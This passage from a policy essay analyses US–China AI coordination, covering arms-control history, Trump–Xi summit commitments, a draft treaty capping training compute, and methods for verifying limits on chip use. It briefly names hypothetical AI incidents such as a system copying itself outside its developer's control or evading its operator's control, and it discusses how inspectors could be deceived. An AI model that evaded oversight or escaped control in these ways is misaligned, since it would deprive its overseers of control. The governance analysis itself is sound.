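This result depends heavily on how the danger ends. Gan's main version assumes that once one country reaches the highest level of capability, the danger from both countries stops, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to defend against the other's. A leader that slows down therefore prolongs the danger. If each country instead remains dangerous until it reaches that level itself, slowing down alone no longer adds to the danger but hardly reduces it. The chance of catastrophe is then 99% in a race, 99% with the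 risk ceiling and 97% with older models.

In that version, the chance is still 94% even with the 12-month pause, but it falls to 47% if the follower also adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. This is a good argument for sharing safety methods with a rival, as the Center for American Progress recommends. The simulations are a much weaker argument against Amodei's wait, because the harm disappears when one uncertain assumption changes.

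### Why inspection can be dangerous

Gan counts the money and staff that monitoring requires but leaves out what it might reveal. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think the risk of revealing too much is the main reason rivals seldom limit their weapons.

Coe and Vaynman start by asking why arms control deals are rare. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, they would catch a cheat at once, and neither country would need to trust the other. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection did no harm, two countries could always find a deal that both preferred to an arms race, however tempting it was to cheat.

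An inspection that reveals cheating can also expose secrets. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. A workable agreement has to allow enough inspection to deter cheating without leaving the inspected country vulnerable, and sometimes no amount of inspection does both.

Rival states don't need to trust each other or admit inspectors when each can check the other's compliance from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls. The same governments failed to limit aircraft because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspectors might have caught that, but Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have seen how low its military supplies had fallen.

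A government can also misread a refusal to allow inspections. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam had good reason to keep inspectors out of his residences and security office, because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. If China refused to open a data centre to inspectors, that alone would be weak evidence that it was cheating.

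A large data centre, like a battleship, is hard to hide. But its purpose, like that of an aircraft, is hard to tell from outside, since its chips could be training a banned model or serving customers. The same building may also hold military work and a company's most valuable models, and an inspector who copied one of those models could wipe out much of the leader's advantage.

If governments counted that danger as part of the cost of monitoring, Gan's agreement could fail on the first day, since doubling the cost is enough to rule it out. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe technical checks that would confirm compliance without revealing secrets, but most of these checks need years of development. They point out that physical inspections can often fill in until then. However, inspections require physical access, which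 exposes the most secrets.

### Inspecting Soviet missiles

The history of one missile treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes reduce the conflict. In the early 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. The missiles sat on launchers that could move at night, so satellites could not reliably track them.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused because it thought the Americans would use the visits to study its other weapons. American officials eventually realized that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors the same access to American factories, including those that worked on stealth technology.

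In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for access to only one production plant. Its experts devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders meanwhile decided that their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. Both knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they thought the inspections were good enough.

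Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted better relations with the West, and this probably contributed to the treaty along with better inspections. But the two sides argued about inspections until the end, after they had agreed how many missiles to give up, which suggests that poorly designed inspections could have prevented a deal.

Some Cold War agreements needed no inspectors. The SALT I talks on strategic missiles succeeded where a similar American proposal had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the arrival of spy satellites. Satellites could count fixed missile silos, so neither country had to let in the other's inspectors.

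Good verification did not make these agreements permanent. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, the INF Treaty was one of several that the parties have since abandoned, and in 2023 Russia stopped taking part in the transparency measures of New START, a later nuclear treaty. Rivals can still reach new agreements when relations are poor. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, notes that countries beyond the United States and Russia have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones.

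### Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how states can violate a treaty that lacks verification. It banned the development and production of biological weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a very large secret weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992.

The Soviet Union could hide its biological weapons programme fairly easily. It put the programme in closed cities that most maps left out (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*). Much of the equipment also had civilian uses, such as making vaccines. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed scores of people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave other countries no right to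 go and check.

The case partly fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, since a ban on something easy to hide did not restrain a country that wanted to cheat. But the theory also implies that countries would not bother to make such a deal. The United States probably accepted it because cheating by the other side would do it little harm. President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, and nuclear weapons could deter an attack. In the two-country game, the United States did nearly as well by showing restraint alone as it would have if both countries had.

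The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, but an AI treaty without one would be much riskier. Most governments would worry more about a rival's secret superintelligence than about its secret biological weapons. Inspections would also be hard to add later. In 2001, the United States rejected a plan to check compliance with the convention, partly because it feared that inspections would expose secrets of its biodefence work and its drug companies.

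### Whether it helps to know a rival's strength

Inspections may reveal whether a rival is cheating and also how capable it is. Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that knowing a rival's capabilities can make a race either safer or more dangerous.

In one model, two countries compete to build a powerful technology, and each can go faster by spending less on safety. A disaster would hurt both. If they learn that they are far apart, they compete less, because cutting corners is unlikely to change who wins. If they learn that they are close, both cut corners. Which effect is stronger depends on how likely a small lead is to bring victory. Openness about capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy when a small lead almost guarantees victory, but safer when a small lead matters less.

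Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four long-range missiles to its own 40.

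The example of dangerous openness is the public launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, which showed Americans that the space race was close and led them to speed up. But Khrushchev's boast and the Sputnik launch both date from October 1957 and involved the same two governments, so it is hard to separate their effects. The examples show that the model is plausible, but they don't really test it.

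Tests showing that China's AI is close behind could tempt both countries to cut corners if a lead of a few months would be decisive. Bauschard doubts that it would be, in which case the same tests could discourage a reckless race. Governments cannot keep all such results secret anyway, since anyone can test a model once a company releases it.

The model covers only races, not agreements. In an agreement, each country needs to know whether the other is complying, which is different from knowing how capable it is. The sensor at the missile plant, for example, identified banned missiles without showing how good the permitted ones were. An AI inspection could similarly confirm that nobody had exceeded a limit on training without revealing how well the resulting AI systems performed.

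### Deterrence by sabotage

Some researchers want to rely on threats instead of agreements. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that each major power should threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would start with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and bomb data centres only as a last resort. In the two-country game, the threat works by lowering the payoff for racing alone to less than 12.

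Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this deserves study, particularly if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance seemed imminent, but they doubt it would work for long. Algorithms and chips would keep improving until a country no longer needed a large data centre that a rival could attack. Like Gan's pause, the threat might give safety researchers more time and then stop working.

They also worry about escalation. A government would guard such a project closely, and it could use AI to find and fix weaknesses in its software. If cyberattacks stopped working, its rival would have to choose between giving up and bombing the project, and a threat to bomb a nuclear power is hard to believe.

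States that rely on sabotage also need good information, since they cannot attack a secret project they have not found. Sabotage also makes mistakes more dangerous. If a country wrongly believes that its rival has broken a pause, accusing the rival may restart a race, but bombing its data centre would be an attack on a country that had kept to the pause.

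## Forms of coordination, from an incident hotline to a verified halt

The more an AI agreement requires a country to give up, the more its rival will want to inspect. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to keep talking, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to the US Treasury Secretary, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. These commitments don't need inspectors, but a verified halt would need them in data centres in both countries and probably in many others.

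| Form | What the parties do | What a rival could check | What a cheat would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Warn each other of serious AI incidents | Nothing, until the incident comes out some other way | Time to hide a mistake or a weakness |
| Human control of military decisions | Keep a person in the decision to act | Almost nothing | Speed in a war |
| Safety in parallel | Regulate at home and exchange testing methods | Laws and published test results | The other side's methods for free |
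| Coalition of democracies | Adopt common standards and perhaps a common pace | Company records, through outside evaluators and courts | Customers, at an ally's expense |
| Chips for safety | One side sells more chips, the other does more safety work | Chip deliveries, and safety work only roughly | Chips that the seller cannot take back |
| Pause with a set end | Stop making models more capable for some years | Chips, data centres and training runs | A lead when the pause ends |
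| Halt with no set end | Cap training and ban some research | The same, plus what researchers do | Possibly superintelligence |

### What Trump and Xi agreed at three summits

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. In Beijing they agreed only to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a "protocol", mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

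The September agreement went a little further. Shortly before Xi's visit, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security, as The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reported. After the summit, the White House issued a fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announcing that the two countries had established a Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They had also "agreed to establish" a communication channel for incidents.

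The two governments had only agreed to hold a dialogue and promised to set up a channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Neither government announced a commitment to test models, delay releases or limit training. Trump told reporters that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News.

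Each government published its own account of the summit. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The accounts differ even on what to call the technology. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson said only that China "respects the phrase used by the US side", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. This disagreement over a name is harmless, but the two governments could also disagree over the word "incident".

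On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) adds that he expected each country to use the channel to report serious incidents involving its own models. This was the most specific public description of the dialogue so far, but it covered only what Bessent expected, and a government can exchange testing practices without requiring anyone to follow them.

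The dialogue may already have met, depending on what counts as a meeting. China's commerce ministry called the September talks in New York the first AI dialogue, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November, within the White House's deadline. Public accounts of that day describe a conversation between the leaders but mention no separate session of officials or experts, so it is unclear whether the promised exchange took place.

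Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump came home speaking of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He gave no details and ruled out regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". China's account of the Shenzhen meeting was no more specific. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate more closely against AI's security risks and to keep AI under human control.

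### The unwritten promise about military decisions

The most definite result of the Shenzhen meeting is a promise about military AI that Bessent described to CNBC the next day. He said broadly that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and more narrowly that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

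Under the narrow version, a general could approve an air campaign and leave software to choose thousands of targets. The broad version would require a person to take part in choosing each target, but would not set a minimum time for doing so. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains the promise, so nobody can tell which version the leaders meant.

Trump and Xi did not put their AI promise in writing, although on the same day they and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The AI promise may have been too vague or too recent to draft, or one side may not have wanted to sign it. It is weaker than the 2024 understanding that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which both governments confirmed.

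A rival could hardly check the promise even if it were in writing, because an attack looks the same from outside whether an officer studied the order or just pressed a button. A country that broke the promise would gain speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has wanted AI so it can decide faster than its opponents. The Pentagon is also investing in autonomy, and in September it announced an Autonomous Warfare Command.

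A promise that nobody can verify may still help if each side has its own reasons to keep it. Liao argues that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A government that wants to keep control of its army has reason to prevent that, whatever its rival does. He also thinks both countries lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Working through such scenarios together would be a sensible use of the dialogue and would reveal few secrets.

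Bessent insists that the promise has "nothing to do with competition". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* notes that Washington tightened its chip controls in the same week, which supports him. The two governments can evidently agree on something small while trying to hold each other back.

### What the incident channel would need

A government can only report what it knows. OpenAI was slow to trace the break-in at Hugging Face. If the victim had been Chinese, Washington could not have used a hotline to warn Beijing until the company had traced it. A hotline therefore depends on each country's domestic reporting rules. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would help, and so would the disclosure rules that China's planning agency promised in November.

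The governments also need to agree on what to report. They could write a short list of triggers, such as an AI system copying itself outside its developer's control or attacking a foreign network without instructions. Experts from both countries have already worked on defining such terms. At an unofficial meeting in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 participants used specific cases to compare what each side means by "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

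A government will sometimes stay silent when the news is embarrassing or would show a rival where its defences are weak. But silence is risky if the other side is likely to notice the attack anyway and may think it was deliberate. The channel is most useful when the government at fault badly wants its rival to believe that the attack was an accident. Bessent's plan would cover those cases at almost no cost.

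### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each government regulates its own developers for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. The two sides also exchange methods for finding and containing dangerous abilities. Sheehan treats any binding agreement that results as a bonus.

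The exchange would focus on tests, such as whether a model can design a new pathogen or deliberately evade its operator's control. Testing methods are immature in both countries. Developers keep updating a model after it is tested, and users keep discovering new abilities in it. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) suggests starting with how to organize red teams, the specialists who try to make a model misbehave before its release.

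Singer would withhold some information, including the prompts that get a model to disclose sensitive data and the specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into models. Sheehan sees the same difficulty, since learning how to test for an ability can be close to learning how to build it. If the details are too dangerous to share, he would have officials discuss their general approach instead. Singer also wants American companies to help prepare the talks because they know best which details would reveal secrets, though they have their own interests.

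China has more to contribute than it did at the Geneva talks of 2024. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's findings. But this is one laboratory's work, and it does not show what Chinese companies do before they release a model.

Sheehan's other aim is to let each government see what the other is doing about safety. Without that information, he argues, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned caution to win the race. But governments may need to be careful about what they share, because in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, two rivals who learn that they are nearly level may both cut corners on safety. Describing a safeguard reveals less about a country's position in the race than sharing test scores.

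Under this approach, a government acting in its own interest may still do too little. It alone bears the disadvantages of slowing its companies down, while other countries share the benefit. If a country gains more from racing alone than from joint restraint, learning about a rival's safeguards does not change that. Sheehan admits that his approach might not be enough and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they put on AI in their competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

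The case for starting here anyway is that a stricter agreement would need the same measures. A country with no register of its frontier models, no tests and no duty to report incidents could not prove it was complying with a pause even if it wanted to.

### A coalition of democracies

As the second of Amodei's three steps, democracies could agree on common rules before they approach China. Members might require the same safety tests or limit how fast their companies improve their models. Checking compliance would be fairly easy, because outside evaluators already work inside some of the companies and courts can punish false statements. Allied governments also already share sensitive work, as when British and American testers examined Kimi K3 together. A member would most likely cheat by enforcing the rules less strictly on its own national champion, which would win the company some customers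 but wouldn't make allies fear conquest.

Nearly all the companies such a coalition would slow down are American, so Canada and France would give up little by promising to limit frontier training. An American critic could call the arrangement unilateral restraint, even though other countries had signed it. As with unilateral restraint, the delay must not exceed the lead over China.

Allies do, however, give the coalition more control over the chip supply. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and Japan and the Netherlands make much of the equipment that chip factories need. Together with the United States, they could sell chips only to buyers who accept the coalition's safety rules. They could also close some of the routes Chinese companies use to get around export controls, which would lengthen the lead and allow a longer slowdown.

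The 22 leaders who endorsed the September call for control of frontier models would be obvious members of a coalition. In Gallup's survey, more Americans preferred working with a broad group of allies than chose any other option. The main obstacle is the Trump administration. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, and a coalition without the United States would include almost no frontier developers.

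In July China also launched a group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council against safety measures that become "instruments of denial of technology". If each group wrote its own tests and definitions, a later agreement between them would be harder to draft. The groups could reduce that problem by publishing their tests and accepting each other's results where the methods match.

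### Why Carnegie's experts reject chips for safety

Singer and Sheehan both reject a "chips for safety" bargain, in which the United States would relax its export controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. The trade seems natural because looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September, and the United States can offer little else that he wants as much. Singer says the idea deserved rejection in 2024 and still does, and he considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. Sheehan objects that safety work needs people who actually want to solve the problem.

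The chips and the safety work being traded are also hard to compare. Customs officers can count chips, but safety work has no agreed unit of measurement, and China could technically keep its promise by running tests that find nothing. If the deal broke down, China would keep the chips. Having more chips would also leave less time to respond if China later broke a pause.

Discussing AI separately from chip export controls has some support in both countries. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI in New York, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP in May that separate meetings on chips might create a better atmosphere. This separation protects the US controls, while China's grievance over them remains an issue for other talks.

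An American who wants a pause may therefore have to reconsider chip sales eventually. Tying sales to inspections would be easier to defend than tying them to promises. China might, for example, buy chips for data centres that inspectors could visit, and lose further deliveries if it refused a visit. It is doubtful that Beijing would accept this. Bessent says that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under licence, because it wants to build its own supply.

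### Plan A, a pause with a date for its end

Governments could make promises that go further than exchanging methods but stop short of a halt. At the Security Council in September, Amodei proposed starting with a commitment every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the alerts, which are easier because they don't require verification first.

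The AI Futures Project's Plan A is much more ambitious. Under the plan, governments reach an agreement in 2029, pause development of more capable AI in 2035 and restart it in 2040. A country that cheated during the pause could hope to be ahead when everyone else started again.

Governments that signed in 2029 could use the six years before the pause to build the technical verification checks that are not ready yet, test them in each other's data centres and fix what failed before anything important depended on them. The two countries could also record their chip purchases as they made them, instead of trying to reconstruct the total afterwards.

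But the dangerous period may come sooner. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, a year before the agreement would exist. METR's simple forecast is 2032, three years before the pause would begin. If either is right, the agreement would have to restrain automated research from its first day, and waiting until 2035 to stop would be reckless. The dates make more sense if AI improves more slowly than the companies expect, or if governments have already slowed it down.

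Five years is also far longer than cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. A cap on new chips would help, but it would hurt every business that runs existing models, so it might be the hardest part of the plan to win support for.

A fixed end makes cheating less rewarding over time than it would be under an open-ended halt. As 2040 approached, a country that cheated would have less and less time to benefit before its rival legally restarted. But both countries would spend the last year or two preparing to resume development as fast as possible, and they might leave the pause as suspicious of each other as they entered it. Agreeing in advance on the conditions for restarting, including which safety problems researchers must have solved, would help with both problems.

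### The draft agreement for a halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went furthest in November 2025 by drafting a treaty, article by article. Its halt would last until AI development could proceed without the risk of extinction. Existing AI applications could stay in use.

Under the draft, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to report it first. Further training of an existing model would have a lower cap of 10²³ operations, because it can now add new abilities with little compute.

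The draft's limit of 16 unmonitored chips follows from the limit on training. Its unit is Nvidia's H100, which manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second when it trains a model. Sixteen chips running day and night would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

A small group of hobbyists or a university department could therefore own chips without being able to break the rule soon. But a hundred such groups working together would have 1,600 chips, worth about $50 million, and could pass the cap in 18 days. Splitting a training run between distant sites wastes some of that computing power, but not enough to make the cap safe by itself.

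A government could break the rule without getting ahead, though. A secret run of 10²⁷ operations, ten times the threshold in several current laws, would need nearly 80,000 H100s to finish within a year. The chips would cost about $2.5 billion at the same price and draw more than 100 megawatts. Such a run would be difficult to hide but perhaps not impossible, since the servers in the Supermicro smuggling case were allegedly worth about as much.

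Better methods would make all these numbers smaller. A few more improvements like the one between GPT-4 and Kimi K2 Thinking could give models trained under the cap dangerous abilities. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient or move AI towards superintelligence. This ban is the draft's boldest part but also its weakest, because people can work on algorithms with only a notebook, and the same mathematics may serve a permitted purpose. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, intelligence and people willing to report their colleagues.

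Supporters of a halt have a few legislators on their side, such as Greg Casar, but few other allies in either government, and Trump has said that America will not put on the brakes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist. They are writing for a future in which a disaster or a series of alarming tests has changed leaders' minds. It is reasonable to have a text ready, because frightened governments may have only months to negotiate.

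### How inspectors could check a limit on training

To verify a limit, inspectors need to find out how many chips a country has, where they are and what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart examine ways to do all three in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Some of these methods require only access to buildings and records, while others need technology that nobody has finished developing.

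| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres that nobody declared | Ready | Reveals little about how the owner uses the chips |
| Factory and sales records | How many chips a country should have | Mostly ready for new chips | Misses smuggled chips and poorly recorded older ones |
| Counting chips on site | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Ready, if the host allows it | Exposes sensitive buildings |
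| Interviews and rewards for informants | Secret projects and banned research | Ready | Works badly where informants fear prison |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That a site cannot easily do one large training run | Needs testing | Some training needs little communication |
| Re-running samples of past work | Whether the owner's logs are true | Needs research | Requires a computer that both sides trust |
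| Recorders or locks inside chips | What each chip has done, or a limit on what it can do | Needs years of work | Owners may tamper, and old chips lack them |

Verification would start with each country declaring its large data centres, the number and type of chips in each, and what they are for. Inspectors would compare the total number of chips with factory records, which is easier because a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced chips. Each new chip could also be marked before it left the factory.

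Older chips are harder to account for, because outsiders can only estimate how many a company such as DeepSeek has. If inspectors do not know to within tens of thousands how many chips a country owned when the agreement began, they cannot rule out a hidden data centre by counting chips. They would have to look for the building, its cooling and its power supply instead. This uncertainty would matter less after several years of careful records, because old chips break and become outdated.

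Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, since the same equipment can serve customers or train the next model. One approach is to divide the chips into small groups with only slow connections between them. Customers would hardly notice, because answers are short, but a large conventional training run would become extremely slow because its chips constantly exchange results. But some newer training consists largely of having a model attempt problems and grading its attempts, which looks much like serving customers and can work over slower connections.

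Another approach is to audit the work itself. The owner keeps a log of everything its chips have computed and saves copies of each model along the way. Inspectors pick a few stretches at random, repeat them on a separate computer and check whether they get the same result. If the log also accounts for all the time the chips were running, they had no time left for a secret project.

A small sample can be enough to deter cheating. If a fraction f of the log is false and inspectors repeat k stretches, their chance of catching at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. When 5% of the log is false, eight stretches give them a 34% chance, slightly more than Gan's example requires for deterrence. Sixty stretches give them a 95% chance. These odds assume that any false entry they pick will fail the test, which is hard to ensure because honest computations on different machines do not always match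 exactly.

The audit also requires the model and its training data, the things a company or an army would least like to show a rival. Inspectors would need a computer that both governments believe will report only whether the results match. Each side would have to examine the computer's chips and software for hidden ways of leaking data, and neither would want to use a machine the other had built. Nobody yet has such a computer, which would be the AI equivalent of the sensor that negotiators found for the INF Treaty.

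Recorders inside the chips could make visits less intrusive. A chip might keep a tamper-proof summary of its work, or be locked so that it couldn't join a large training run without permission from both governments. China would have good reason to fear that such a lock in an American chip could be used to shut down its hospitals or its army in a crisis. A lock that could be tightened only with both sides' consent would be less threatening, though engineers would have to convince people in Beijing that the chip contained no other lock.

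Until these tools exist, inspectors could live near the largest data centres, watch the cabling and question the staff. If governments accepted these inspections, they would be enough to enforce a cap on very large training runs with reasonable confidence, but they would be a poor way to enforce a ban on research. David Sacks's claim that the United States cannot verify China's promises is therefore too strong for giant data centres, though it is close to the truth for a few skilled researchers testing an idea on borrowed chips.

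## How domestic pressure and distrust act on each other

An American president who wanted a verified pause would have to negotiate it with Beijing and also with the senators, companies and officials at home who could block it. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls this a two-level game, in which a deal between leaders must also satisfy each leader's own legislators, agencies and interest groups.

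Putnam's central idea is the win-set, all the deals that a country's home audience would accept over no deal. Two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap. The home audience can be a group other than a parliament or an electorate. In 1930 Japan's armed forces had a special say over the London Naval Treaty, and China's army and security services could have a similar say over an AI agreement.

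Suppose the two governments are negotiating a joint slowdown, and the main question is how much of the American lead will remain at the end. The Senate would accept any deal that left a lead of at least four months, and the Chinese leadership any deal that left at most six, so a deal that leaves between four and six months can pass in both countries. If American distrust grows and senators insist on seven months, no deal can pass, even if both presidents want one. If senators insist on five, a deal is still possible, and the American negotiator can cite their demand when refusing anything less. President Carter's officials used this tactic in the Panama Canal talks when they warned that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

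Putnam also distinguishes two ways of breaking a promise. In voluntary defection, a leader cheats because they benefit from cheating. In involuntary defection, a leader intends to keep the promise but can't win the domestic approval needed to do so. Inspectors can deter voluntary defection, but they can't help a government whose legislature has refused it the powers it needs to comply.

Distrust of a rival can shrink a country's win-set, the range of international agreements it could ratify at home, until no safety rule is acceptable. It can also lead the country to adopt rules aimed at the rival. Pressure from worried voters may widen the win-set again. The rival also draws its own conclusions from the rules the country adopts at home.

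### The September 2026 dispute over slowing down

Dario Amodei published his call for pacing on Saturday, 12 September. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned that week, warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei the same day, as Business Day reported, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call too, but Bernie Sanders thought it too weak. In The National's *Trump says only AI regulation needed is 'high IQ' president* (2026), Sanders compares it to easing off the accelerator while racing towards a cliff.

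On Sunday, reporters asked Trump about an AI slowdown at his golf resort in Ireland. He said "we could put guardrails", but blamed "very negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would never happen. He said he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that the companies he was dismissing build most of the models America is using to compete with China. Amodei was also worried about China. He told CBS News that day that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China did not slow down, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

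On Monday, Trump wrote that there was a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to Zee News' *Trump vs. Silicon Valley*.

*Targeting China's AI*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". It objected that he wanted to negotiate a joint slowdown only after cutting off China's chips, stopping distillation and widening the American lead. China's foreign ministry was milder. On Monday its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", but in the remarks that Qi quotes he neither accepted nor refused a slowdown.

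Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. European governments said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

Trump thought a slowdown would help China, while Global Times thought it would contain China. They were reacting to different parts of the same plan. Amodei had included chip controls so that America would keep its lead during a slowdown. Trump ignored the controls, while Global Times wrote about little else. The controls might have made a slowdown acceptable in Washington, but they did not win over Trump, and they made it unacceptable in Beijing. In November, Amodei still wanted coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

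Each refusal also gave the other side a stronger argument for refusing. An American who read the Global Times editorial could conclude that China would never join and that America would be slowing down alone. A Chinese official who heard "whoever wins AI wins" could conclude that Washington wanted to win and was using talk of safety as a cover.

Trump might well have refused even without competition from China, though. According to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump's untenable strategy for AI*, David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, tell him that the existential risks are exaggerated, that existing rules are enough and that hasty regulation could help cause a crash. Trump called the AI boom a "Golden Goose", and he still put the economy first when he spoke of joint guardrails after the Shenzhen summit. A promise from Beijing to slow down would therefore have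 removed one of his objections but left the economic one, which may matter to him at least as much.

### Controls that grow out of distrust

Fear of a rival or a hacker can also lead a government to control AI more tightly. In spring 2026, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model "spooked the national security apparatus", according to a Verge article quoted in The Week, and the White House considered a formal review of new models before release. Sacks's departure as Trump's AI adviser in March also helped bring this about.

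Sacks still had influence with Trump. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that he persuaded Trump in a last-minute call in May to scrap an order that would have put models through an extended government review. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who feared that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banks, and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles urged Trump to act anyway. In June, Trump signed a slimmer version, the voluntary framework for early access.

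The same month, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks. In November it extended export controls to advanced chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Amodei had asked for a crackdown on remote access in September, as Stan notes, but by November none of his domestic safety proposals had become law. His request may have had little influence on the new controls, since officials had their own reasons to close that route to American chips.

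These measures restrict AI, but they do different work from the rules that safety campaigners want.

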